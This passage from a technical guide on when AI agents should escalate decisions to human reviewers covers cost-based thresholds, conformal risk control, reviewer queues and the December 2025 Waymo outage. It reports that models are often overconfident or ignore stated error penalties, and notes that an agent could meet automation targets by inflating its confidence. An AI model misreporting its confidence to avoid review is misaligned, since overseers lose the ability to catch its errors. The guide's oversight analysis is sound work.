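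Now suppose that reviewers catch only 80% of defects but never raise a false alarm. One defect in five gets past them, so a review costs 4 + 0.2 × 400d, or 4 + 80d. The bounds become:

- Lower bound: 400d = 4 + 80d, so 320d = 4 and d = 1.25%.
- Upper bound: 40(1 − d) = 4 + 80d, so 36 = 120d and d = 30%.

The upper bound falls sharply because these reviewers approve some defective pages that an automatic block would have stopped. The table gives the average cost per page of each choice.

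| Chance of a defect | Pass | Block | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2.00 | $39.80 | $4.00 | $4.40 |
| 2% | $8.00 | $39.20 | $4.00 | $5.60 |
| 10% | $40.00 | $36.00 | $4.00 | $12.00 |
| 40% | $160.00 | $24.00 | $4.00 | $36.00 |
| 95% | $380.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $80.00 |

When a page has a 40% chance of being bad, blocking it without a review still costs less than asking the weaker reviewer. Developers may find it hard to accept blocking a page that is more likely to be good than bad. A shop could respond by training its reviewers or asking them to reject any page they are unsure about.

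For a reviewer who catches a share s of defects and wrongly rejects a share f of good pages, with M for the cost of a missed defect and B for the cost of a wrong block, the same algebra gives

lower bound = (R + fB) / (sM + fB)

upper bound = ((1 − f)B − R) / ((1 − f)B + (1 − s)M).

If the reviewer who catches 80% of defects also rejects 5% of good pages, the bounds are about 1.9% and 29%. The bounds move closer together as reviewers get worse. For a reviewer who has no false alarms but catches 11% of defects, the bounds meet at the old cut-off of 9.1%, and no page is worth reviewing.

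Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to send a patient home, order a test or start treatment. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* traces this three-way model to work by Pauker and colleagues in 1980. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for an imperfect test that match the two above when the test costs nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* derives two thresholds for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read emails and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, went ahead above the upper one, and asked the user in between.

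The shop can apply its lower bound to the 500-page test from the previous section. After correction for how rare defects are in an ordinary week, the agent's passes look like this:

| Agent's stated confidence in the pass | Pages a week | Defects among them | Chance of a defect | Cost of reviewing them all | Cost of the defects if they ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1,194 | 2.8 | 0.2% | $4,770 | $1,120 |
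| 85% to 94% | 499 | 3.6 | 0.7% | $1,990 | $1,440 |
| Below 85% | 181 | 4.4 | 2.4% | $720 | $1,760 |

Only the bottom row is above the 1% threshold, or the 1.25% threshold for the weaker reviewer, so the shop should review those 181 pages and pass the pages in the other two rows. A person should also review the 127 pages the agent flags, because 23% of them are defective, which is between the bounds for either reviewer. If the shop had used the uncorrected error rates from the test, all three rows would have been above 1%, and it would have reviewed every page the agent passed.

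*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each case can have its own threshold if costs differ. For example, a defect on the payment page might cost $2,000 and one in the footer of an old blog post $20. With a perfect reviewer, the lower bound would be 0.2% for the payment page and 20% for the blog post.

### What agents do when they decide for themselves

Many agents have no explicit threshold, and the model decides as it works whether to go ahead or ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight models make that choice, using a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight.

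The main tests used four datasets of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved an application, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher. A fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was used as a secondary check, and the models tested on it escalated at least 68% of the cases.

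Each case took two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then gave a prediction and a one-sentence reason. In the second turn, the model saw its own prediction and chose to implement it or escalate to a person. The researchers used the hints to vary the expected accuracy and see how the escalation rate responded.

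All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but their baseline escalation rates differed widely. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call the implicit threshold. The last column below applies the basic rule in reverse to show how costly an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

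| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A model with a threshold over 100% would, according to the fitted line, escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. The values are rough, since several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily. None of the thresholds is wrong, because nobody had yet told the models what an error cost. But if a team replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, its agent could escalate far less often with the same instructions. None of these thresholds would suit the web shop, which needs 99% for a pass.

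The researchers also estimated each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy. They measured how often the model escalated without the hint, then found the accuracy at which it had escalated equally often with a hint. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect, because removing the hint may itself change how often a model escalates. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but its estimates under individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

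DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They counted how often each model chose the lower-cost option, with and without extra reasoning before it answered.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
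| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change helped much without the other. With reasoning alone, the model predicted more accurately but escalated less, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini gained from each change separately, perhaps because its reasoning can't be turned off completely. Even with both changes, Qwen3.5-9B made the more expensive choice in about one case in five, and GPT-5-mini in about one in eight. The runs with extra reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the others.

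Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was more than 1. The trained model made the choice with the lower expected cost in 98% to 100% of cases, including cases about films, which its fine-tuning had not covered.

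That result depends on the hint, which gave the model its accuracy, the one number an agent at work doesn't have. Without the hint, the share of cheaper choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. This does little harm when an error costs far more than a review. If an error costs 50 reviews, the threshold is 98%, and an agent that puts its accuracy anywhere from 75% to 85% will escalate. If an error costs 4 reviews, the threshold is 75%, close to the model's guesses, and the model made the cheaper choice only 48% to 68% of the time. So the training taught the model to apply a threshold but didn't make it better at estimating its accuracy.

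### Keeping the threshold outside the model

Other studies also find that models respond weakly to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward for a correct answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls leading models effectively "penalty-blind". It describes a training method that gives 1 point for a correct answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for an error. Models each trained with one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to handle several, which is a drawback for a team whose error penalties change.

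*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) distinguishes how often a model abstains from whether it follows the threshold. The study tested 12 versions of four small open models. When the prompt told them to reply only with an answer or the words "I abstain", the average abstention rate at a threshold of 75% rose from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction. A team whose agent escalates more after a new instruction could easily make the mistake of concluding that the agent is taking costs into account.

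Moon also gave the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring it. Larger models do better. According to Moon, four leading models in an earlier study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. They would still have scored higher at thresholds of 75% and 90% by never answering.

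More reasoning does not reliably help. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which had no proper answer, and gave larger penalties for more harmful errors. When four of the models were tested with reasoning on and off, reasoning led all four to answer more of the answerable questions correctly, but also to answer more of those they should have refused. The overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by up to 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna and fell by 0.06 for MiMo V2.5. Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly when it reasoned without being told the penalties.

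The simplest remedy is for the agent to supply a doubt score and for an ordinary program to compare it with the threshold. The program never gets the comparison wrong, and the shop can change the threshold without retraining anything, but the program can't correct a bad score. Moon applied an outside threshold to recalibrated scores. This worked well at 50% on the kind of question used for the recalibration, but at 75% on a different set of questions it did worse than the plain "I abstain" instruction.

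### Escalating partway through a task

So far the agent has finished its work and has a verdict to act on. During a long task it can also carry on and decide later. Shaikh models this with a junior model that can hand its task to a stronger senior model at any step. If n steps remain and each costs k, an immediate handover is cheaper than finishing alone when

p < q − R/E + nk/E,

where p is the current chance that the junior will succeed and R is the cost of the handover. The last term is the cost of the remaining work as a share of the cost of an error. Early in a task a handover saves more work, so the threshold is higher. In Shaikh's simulation there are 40 steps, each costing 0.2% as much as an error. A handover costs 15% as much as an error, and the senior is right 90% of the time. The threshold starts at 82.8% and falls to 75% at the last step.

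This version leaves out what the junior might learn by continuing. The simulated tasks start with a 60% chance of success, below the 82.8% threshold, so the junior hands over 62% of them after a single step. Shaikh therefore also calculates the best policy by working backwards from the last step, comparing a handover at each point with taking one more step and acting optimally afterwards. Because each step costs little and is informative, the best policy is to delay handover, with a threshold that stays between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it jumps to 75%.

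| Policy in the simulation | Tasks handed over | Correct results | Cost of the work per task, as a share of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare only with finishing alone | 68% | 93.4% | 12.9% |
| Allow for evidence still to come | 40% | 96.0% | 11.1% |

The threshold doesn't always rise or fall steadily. When Shaikh made each step cost ten times as much, the threshold stayed near 100% for the first 20 steps, dropped to about 20% by step 37 and then began to rise again. Whether an agent should ask early therefore depends on the cost of its next step and how much it is likely to learn from that step.

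Shaikh's test on real models covered 257 programming tasks and used one constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether a moving threshold is better. The junior model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the share solved rose from 62.3% to 74.7%. This approach reached about 75% with 30% fewer generated tokens than letting the junior finish before deciding. That comparison treats the larger model's tokens as no more expensive than the smaller model's, so it overstates the benefit of any policy that hands over early.

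The senior in this work is another model, and the formula changes when the senior is a human reviewer. A senior model takes over the rest of the task, so escalating saves the junior model's remaining steps. A human reviewer usually answers one question and hands the task back. The agent then does the remaining work either way, so that work drops out of the comparison. The comparison should instead count the work that a wrong assumption would waste.

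Suppose the shop's agent is restyling the sale banner on 60 pages at $0.50 a page, and it is 80% sure what "less prominent" means. Starting without asking wastes an average of 20% × $30, or $6, so a question that costs $4 is worth asking before the first page. Halfway through, the question could prevent an average of only $3 of further waste. It might still be worth asking then, because a wrong banner would also do harm once it shipped.

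The cost of a person's time also varies. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption costs more when someone is concentrating on another task. LookOut's users took longer to accept an offer of help after opening a long email than a short one, so the program learned to wait before offering. People may also take hours to reply, and any cost of that delay should be included in R. Both points are reasons for the web shop to collect questions that can wait and send them to the reviewer together.

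Easily gathered evidence is still valuable here, so an agent should reload a half-loaded page before spending $4 of a reviewer's time. Shaikh's warning about confident mistakes also applies. When up to 30% of the failing tasks in the simulation looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks the junior handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though it needed more help.

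### When the costs are guesses

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects to cost-based methods in general because they rely on error costs that are usually unavailable in practice. The objection applies to the web shop too. Its $400 figure is an average over lost sales, refunds and annoyed customers, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

In the example where an error costs four reviews, that would matter a great deal. If an error really costs 12 reviews, the threshold should be 92% instead of 75%, and if it costs one and a third, 25%. At the shop, the bounds on the chance of a defect would move like this:

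| True cost of a missed defect | Bounds with a perfect reviewer | Bounds if reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| $133 | 3% and 90% | 3.75% and 54% |
| $400 | 1% and 90% | 1.25% and 30% |
| $1,200 | 0.33% and 90% | 0.42% and 13% |

With a perfect reviewer, the upper bound depends only on the costs of a review and a wrong block. The bound would be 70% if a wrong block cost a third of the estimated $40, and 97% if it cost three times as much.

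A wrong bound costs money only on pages whose chance of a defect lies between the bound in use and the correct one. In the earlier example of three groups of passed pages, assume the reviewer makes no mistakes. If a missed defect actually costs $1,200, the shop should also review the middle group, and leaving it out costs about $2,330 a week. If a missed defect costs $133, the shop should not review even the bottom group, but doing so wastes only about $140 a week. Underestimating the cost of a missed defect is therefore the more expensive mistake for this shop. Other shops can repeat the calculation with their own pages, since the result depends on how many fall between the bounds.

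Setting the threshold by feel still means guessing at costs because, as Horvitz observes, a threshold chosen directly implies a set of costs that nobody has stated. By the basic rule, a manager who lets the agent pass any page at 95% confidence is treating a missed defect as costing the same as 20 reviews, or $80. On seeing that figure, the manager may well want to change it.

Even experts' intuitive thresholds can differ greatly from calculated ones. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors in the studies they reviewed would treat a patient for tuberculosis only if the chance of disease reached a threshold of 20% to 50%. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. The doctors' estimates of the individual harms were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when people combine them. Doctors also appear to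 feel worse about harm from a treatment they gave than about harm from withholding one. In one study, including cost and regret raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. Part of the gap may therefore be a real concern that the simple formula leaves out, and a shop whose developers hate wrong blocks could likewise give them more weight.

People often find it easier to compare mistakes than to price them. Lei and colleagues used comparisons to set the penalties in UtilityBench. Language models saw four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model turned those choices into a scale, and people checked a sample. The shop's staff could rank defects in the same way, from a misaligned footer to a wrong total at checkout. The ranking gives only relative costs, so someone would still have to put a dollar figure on one or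 two of the defects.

Trying an extreme value also helps. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates mixed teams of people and agents, tests its conclusions with a deliberately pessimistic case in which agents cost ten times as much as in its most capable tier. If a missed defect cost the shop $4,000, the lower bound would fall to 0.1%, all three groups of passed pages would need a review, and the shop would save nothing by letting the agent pass pages alone. Before relying on the 1% bound, the shop should check whether $4,000 is plausible, for example against the cost of its last few serious defects.

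## Balancing the share automated against error limits and reviewers' time

A team may not be able to set its threshold based on costs alone. Management may ask for 90% automation, a customer may cap the share of faulty pages, or only one person may be available to do reviews. Fixing the automation rate, the error rate or the review time affects the other two, so the team needs to know how they are related.

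### The curve of errors against automation

Suppose the agent ranks all 2,000 screenshots by its confidence that the page is fit to ship, passes the higher-confidence ones and escalates the rest. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent never blocks a page itself and reviewers make no mistakes. The 200 lowest-confidence screenshots contain 26 of the week's 40 defects, the next 400 contain 10, and the remaining 1,400 contain 4.

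| Share automated | Screenshots escalated | Review time | Defects shipped | Error rate among automated passes | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | None | 40 | 2.0% | $16,000 |
| 90% | 200 | 10 hours | 14 | 0.8% | $6,400 |
| 70% | 600 | 30 hours | 4 | 0.3% | $4,000 |
| 0% | 2,000 | 100 hours | 0 | None | $8,000 |

As the share automated grows, the error rate rises slowly at first, then steeply. Automating the safest 70% of screenshots lets 4 defects through, automating the next 20% adds 10 more, and automating the last 10% adds another 26.

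This curve comes from selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer. In that field, coverage is the share of cases a model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, credits the underlying theory to Chow's 1970 rule and El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work. *CORA* (2026), which describes a safeguard for agents that operate phones, cites papers by Geifman and El-Yaniv from 2017 and 2019 for the trade-off between coverage and risk.

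The shape of the curve depends on how well the doubt score ranks the screenshots. With a random score, the error rate would stay at about 2% wherever the shop set its threshold. Reviewers would find about 4 defects in 200 escalated screenshots instead of 26, and the week would cost $15,200.

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) measured such curves for language models that judge which of two chatbot answers is better, using human preferences as the standard. The table shows the share of comparisons in one set, MT-Bench, that two older judges could each decide without a human.

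| Highest error rate allowed | Automated by Qwen2.5-7B | Automated by Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 7% |
| 10% | 25% | 54% |
| 15% | 56% | 79% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% |

Without any escalation, the two judges were wrong about a quarter of the time. Lowering the error limit from 10% to 5% cut the share of comparisons the larger judge settled from more than half to almost none, so a customer who asks for a slightly stricter limit may lose nearly all the automation.

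### Why a 90% target loses money here

The web shop pays $2,400 a week more at 90% automation than at 70%, because reviewing the extra 400 screenshots costs $1,600 and prevents $4,000 of damage from defects. Going below 70% is wasteful, since reviewing the remaining 1,400 costs $5,600 and prevents only $1,600 of damage. The cost rule gives the same answer. A review by a perfect reviewer pays for itself when the chance of a defect is above 1%, and that chance is 13% for the screenshots still reviewed at 90% automation, 2.5% for the extra 400 and 0.3% for the remaining 1,400.

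Automating 70% would still cost less than automating 90% if reviewers caught only 80% of the defects they saw. The week would cost $6,880 at 70% and $8,480 at 90%. A finer ranking of the middle 400 would show whether the best share to automate lies between the options in the table.

A manager who insists on 90% is in effect assuming that a missed defect costs less than $160, the point below which those 400 reviews cost more than they save. The lower figure may be right, but then the shop should correct its $400 estimate and recalculate everything that depends on it.

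A better doubt score could make 90% the cheaper choice. If it moved eight of the middle group's ten defects into the top 200, escalating only those 200 would let 6 defects through and cost $3,200. So the target makes more sense as a goal for the people who build the score or fix the unstable screenshots that cause needless doubt than as an order to move the threshold. The shop should also track the defects that the agent passes, since an agent can reach any automation target just by reporting higher confidence.

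### Setting the threshold by quantile to fit a review budget

When reviewers are few, the shop can set the threshold by how much time they have. At three minutes a review, 30 hours a week is enough for 600 screenshots, or 30% of the total. The shop takes the doubt scores from recent weeks and finds the score that 70% of them fall below, known as the 70th percentile or the 0.7 quantile. Screenshots above it go to a reviewer. With only 10 hours, the threshold would be the 90th percentile.

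This needs no labelled cases, because the score only has to rank cases well. When an agent can escalate at any step of a task, a single step above the threshold triggers a handover, so LEASH, the system from Wang and colleagues, takes the quantile over each run's highest score. A quantile over single steps would escalate far too often. If 5% of steps exceeded the threshold independently, 64% of 20-step runs would contain at least one such step.

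A threshold based on past scores doesn't keep the number of escalations constant. If a faulty release makes the agent unsure about half the pages, the reviewer gets 1,000 screenshots instead of 600. The shop could instead collect the whole week's screenshots and send only the 600 the agent is least sure about. That protects the reviewer's time, but more defects will ship in the weeks with the most defects.

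If some defects are much more expensive than others, a fixed review budget prevents more loss when the agent ranks pages by expected loss. A payment page with a 2% chance of a $2,000 defect (an expected loss of $40) should come before a blog post with a 20% chance of a $20 defect ($4).

The shop can also reconsider its review budget. An hour of review costs $80 and covers 20 screenshots. Twenty screenshots from the middle group contain half a defect on average, worth $200, but 20 from the last group contain only about $23 worth of defects. A shop with 10 hours of review time should therefore add another 20 hours, but not another 90.

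### Checking whether an error limit is achievable

Now suppose a customer's contract says that no more than 0.5% of the pages that ship without review may be defective. Before choosing a threshold, the shop can work out the fewest escalations that could possibly meet the limit. Let μ be the error rate with no escalation and α the limit. Even a perfect score, which escalates only wrong verdicts, has to escalate a share a large enough that the remaining errors, μ − a, are at most α(1 − a). That gives

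a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

For the shop, with μ at 2% and α at 0.5%, the minimum is 1.5%, or about 30 screenshots a week. Its real score is far from perfect, so if the middle group's ten defects are evenly spread, the shop has to escalate about 450 screenshots to get down to 0.5%.

Kotte calculated this minimum for six open models on tasks such as picking out names in a text or answering factual questions. On one set of questions, the models' average error rate was 80%, so a 10% limit would have required escalating at least 78% of the answers. On a data extraction task with a 3% error rate, the same limit would have required no escalation. No threshold method can get below the minimum, so a team that finds it too high needs a better model or a looser limit.

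Meeting the limit may still not be the cheapest choice. At 450 escalations, the shop would ship nearly 8 defects and pay about $4,900 a week, compared with $4,000 at 600 escalations. A limit of 0.2% could instead require too much review. The last 1,400 screenshots have an error rate of 0.29%, so the shop would have to review them all unless the score can separate good from bad within that group. Reviewing them all would cost $1,400 for each of the four extra defects found.

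### Conformal risk control

If the shop tries thresholds on last month's labelled cases and keeps the one that just meets the limit, its error rate on new cases will often exceed that limit, because the chosen threshold met it partly by chance. When Badshah and colleagues tuned thresholds this way to a 10% limit on MT-Bench, two of the four judges had average error rates of 11.6% and 12.4% on new comparisons.

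Conformal risk control adds a margin for this. The version in *SCOPE* works as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of ordinary cases and have people label them. For each case, record the agent's doubt score and whether its verdict was wrong. These are the calibration cases.
2. Choose the limit α.
3. For each possible threshold, count the m calibration cases that the agent would have settled alone and the k wrong verdicts among them.
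4. Pick the threshold that automates the most cases while (k + 1)/m is no more than α. If no threshold qualifies, escalate everything.
5. Use that threshold on new cases.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case's verdict is wrong. It matters most when there are few calibration cases. Even with no errors, the sample must contain at least 1/α automated cases, which is 200 for a limit of 0.5%.

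Suppose the shop labels one full week of 2,000 screenshots, at a cost of $8,000. With 450 escalations, an average of 7.75 defects would remain among the 1,550 passes. Adding one as a margin gives 8.75/1,550, or 0.56%, which is over the limit. With 500 escalations, the same calculation gives 7.5/1,500, or exactly 0.5%. The margin therefore adds 50 reviews a week, at a cost of $200.

The guarantee is that the error rate among automated verdicts will be no higher than α when averaged over both new cases and possible draws of calibration cases. With the one threshold the shop ends up using, the error rate may still exceed α.

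A stronger version does guarantee this, at a stated level of confidence. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) use the calibration errors to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, and require that bound to stay below α. At the shop, 4 defects among 1,400 passes give an observed rate of 0.29%, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.65%, so even a threshold that escalates 600 cases would fail a 0.5% limit. If the same rate held over three weeks of full labelling (12 defects among 4,200 passes), the bound would fall to 0.46% and the threshold would pass. Those labels would cost $24,000. A customer who wants a guarantee should be told which kind is on offer and what the stronger one costs.

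Strictly speaking, the stated confidence applies only to a threshold fixed in advance. Searching hundreds of thresholds for the best one makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter variant that corrects for the search. Kotte avoids the problem by starting with the strictest threshold, loosening it step by step and stopping at the first one that fails.

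### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. *SCOPE* requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probability of any result. This condition fails if the shop redesigns its site, changes browsers or starts its Christmas sale. It also fails if the shop calibrates on its 500-page seeded test. Defects are so common in that test that the procedure would find no threshold within a 0.5% limit and would escalate everything.

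The guarantee can fail when the assumption doesn't hold. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's overall error rate was above the limit. The thresholds failed to keep errors within the limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. Updating the threshold after each case didn't fix any of the 14, although it helped a lot when the data changed gradually.

The limit also applies only to the average over all automated cases. The shop could meet 0.5% overall while 5% of its checkout pages shipped with defects, if checkout pages were a small part of the total. Setting a separate limit for checkout pages would fix this, but the shop would need enough labelled checkout pages to calibrate on.

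### Judges and agents with calibrated thresholds

*SCOPE* calculates the doubt score by asking the judge twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. If a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60% and the doubt score is high. Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 comparisons from each of three benchmarks and split them in half 1,000 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. With a 10% error limit, the error rate averaged 9.7% to 9.9% for every combination of judge and benchmark, while the share automated ranged from 25% to 98%.

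A simple rule based on the judge's raw confidence had error rates of 18% to 25% on MT-Bench for the same 10% limit. *SCOPE* also usually automated more than hand-tuned thresholds, but those used a simpler doubt score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the threshold method. All four judges are old models. A current one should automate more at the same error limit, though the procedure would be the same.

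*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* adds a web search between automated judgment and escalation. A judge first assesses from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If its uncertainty is above one threshold, it searches the web and judges again. If its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, it abstains. The procedure calibrates both thresholds together. With a 20% error limit, one judge settled about 45% of the questions in a trivia dataset without searching. Badshah and colleagues excluded the abstentions from their results instead of sending them to human reviewers, so the study doesn't show how accurate the full process would be with human review.

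Papers that apply these methods to agents limit different things. *CORA* limits how often a phone agent carries out a harmful action. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for desktop-computer agents, tested on 361 tasks, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. At the shop, a guarantee of that kind would cap needless reviews but not missed defects. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calibrates when a robot should ask an expert for help. It evaluates each threshold by whether whole tasks succeed, because one uncertain movement changes every situation that follows.

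*CRC-Router* (2026), on medical agents, limits the chance that a finding is both accepted and wrong. This can be a much looser limit than the one in *SCOPE*, which applies to the error rate among accepted cases. If an agent accepts 10% of cases and gets half of those wrong, only 5% of all cases are both accepted and wrong, but the error rate among accepted cases is 50%. At the shop with 600 escalations, the two figures are close, at 0.2% and 0.29%. A contract should still specify which one it limits.

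### Why busy reviewers cause long waits

An average of 30 review hours a week doesn't mean that one person with 30 hours can handle the work promptly. Escalations arrive irregularly, and whenever several come close together, some have to wait. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for a single reviewer, if cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly around their average:

average wait = review time × u / (1 − u),

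where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. For three-minute reviews:

| Reviewer busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | Nearly 5 hours |

If every review took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would still rise in the same way. This is because reviewers can't use idle time to work on cases that haven't arrived yet, and the backlog from a busy spell takes a long time to clear when they have little slack.

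A reviewer who works 40 hours a week and receives 600 escalations is busy 75% of the time, and cases wait an average of nine minutes. At 760 escalations, 27% more, the reviewer is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is more than six times as long. At 800 or more, the queue keeps growing. A team that chooses its threshold by quantile should therefore aim to fill perhaps 80% of its reviewers' hours. If two reviewers who are each busy 80% of the time share one queue, the average wait is about five minutes, compared with 12 minutes if they have separate queues.

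How much a wait for review matters depends on how urgent the work is. An hour's delay is harmless for a page due out next week, but it can be harmful for a release that fixes a broken checkout. Escalating urgent work therefore becomes less attractive as the review queue grows.

The formula also assumes that escalations arrive independently, but at a web shop they often don't. If one release makes the agent escalate 60 screenshots at once, the average wait is almost an hour and a half, even if the reviewer has no other work that day.

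### The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, faced many escalations with the same cause on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks early on, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages. During a larger outage one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests came at once that they created a backlog.

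Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed. A car waits until its request is answered, so some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day.

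Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, not only those involving dark signals. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

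The delays affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold.

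Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems. Each request was reasonable on its own, and on an ordinary day someone would have answered it promptly. The plan failed because one event triggered the same kind of request from hundreds of cars.

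More staff would have helped only up to a point. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, though the number on the night of the outage may have been different. At that level, simultaneous requests from 700 cars would mean ten per assistant. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. The order of the answers may also matter. A Stanford CIS commentary notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering each car separately could leave the jam in place until the right car moved.

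By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes to reduce the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so staff can act earlier. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March, the company said it had also created a triage system for urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training. It would not say when it would have more capacity.

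Marking a region replaces hundreds of separate questions with one decision by someone who can see the whole situation. It also means cars cross more dark intersections without a person's confirmation. Whether that is less safe depends on how often assistants used to tell cars to wait, which Waymo's filing doesn't report.

A similar outage could affect the web shop. If the server that supplies its fonts fails, all 2,000 screenshots will change, and the agent may escalate every one, creating 100 hours of work for reviewers. The agent should notice that the differences are alike and ask one question about the fonts. It also needs a rule for what happens to pages while it waits for an answer. Holding them back is usually safe, but, like stopping a car, it can sometimes cause harm, so the shop should decide in advance which urgent repairs may go out without waiting.

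## Whether agents ask for help at the right time

The thresholds in the last two sections work on a doubt score, so they have no effect when the agent reports no doubt. Suppose a ticket asks the web shop's agent to check that "large orders" ship free, without defining "large". The agent assumes it means over $100. It finds that every basket above $100 ships free and every basket below $100 has a delivery charge, so it passes the pages with 99.5% confidence, and the program that applies the threshold lets them through. If the shop had promised free delivery from $75, customers with $80 baskets are wrongly charged for delivery.

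To prevent this, the agent has to notice the missing definition and ask. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) calls this skill selective escalation. An agent with this skill can recognise, partway through a task, that more searching or reasoning won't supply what it's missing, and then asks someone who knows more.

### Scoring the questions an agent asks

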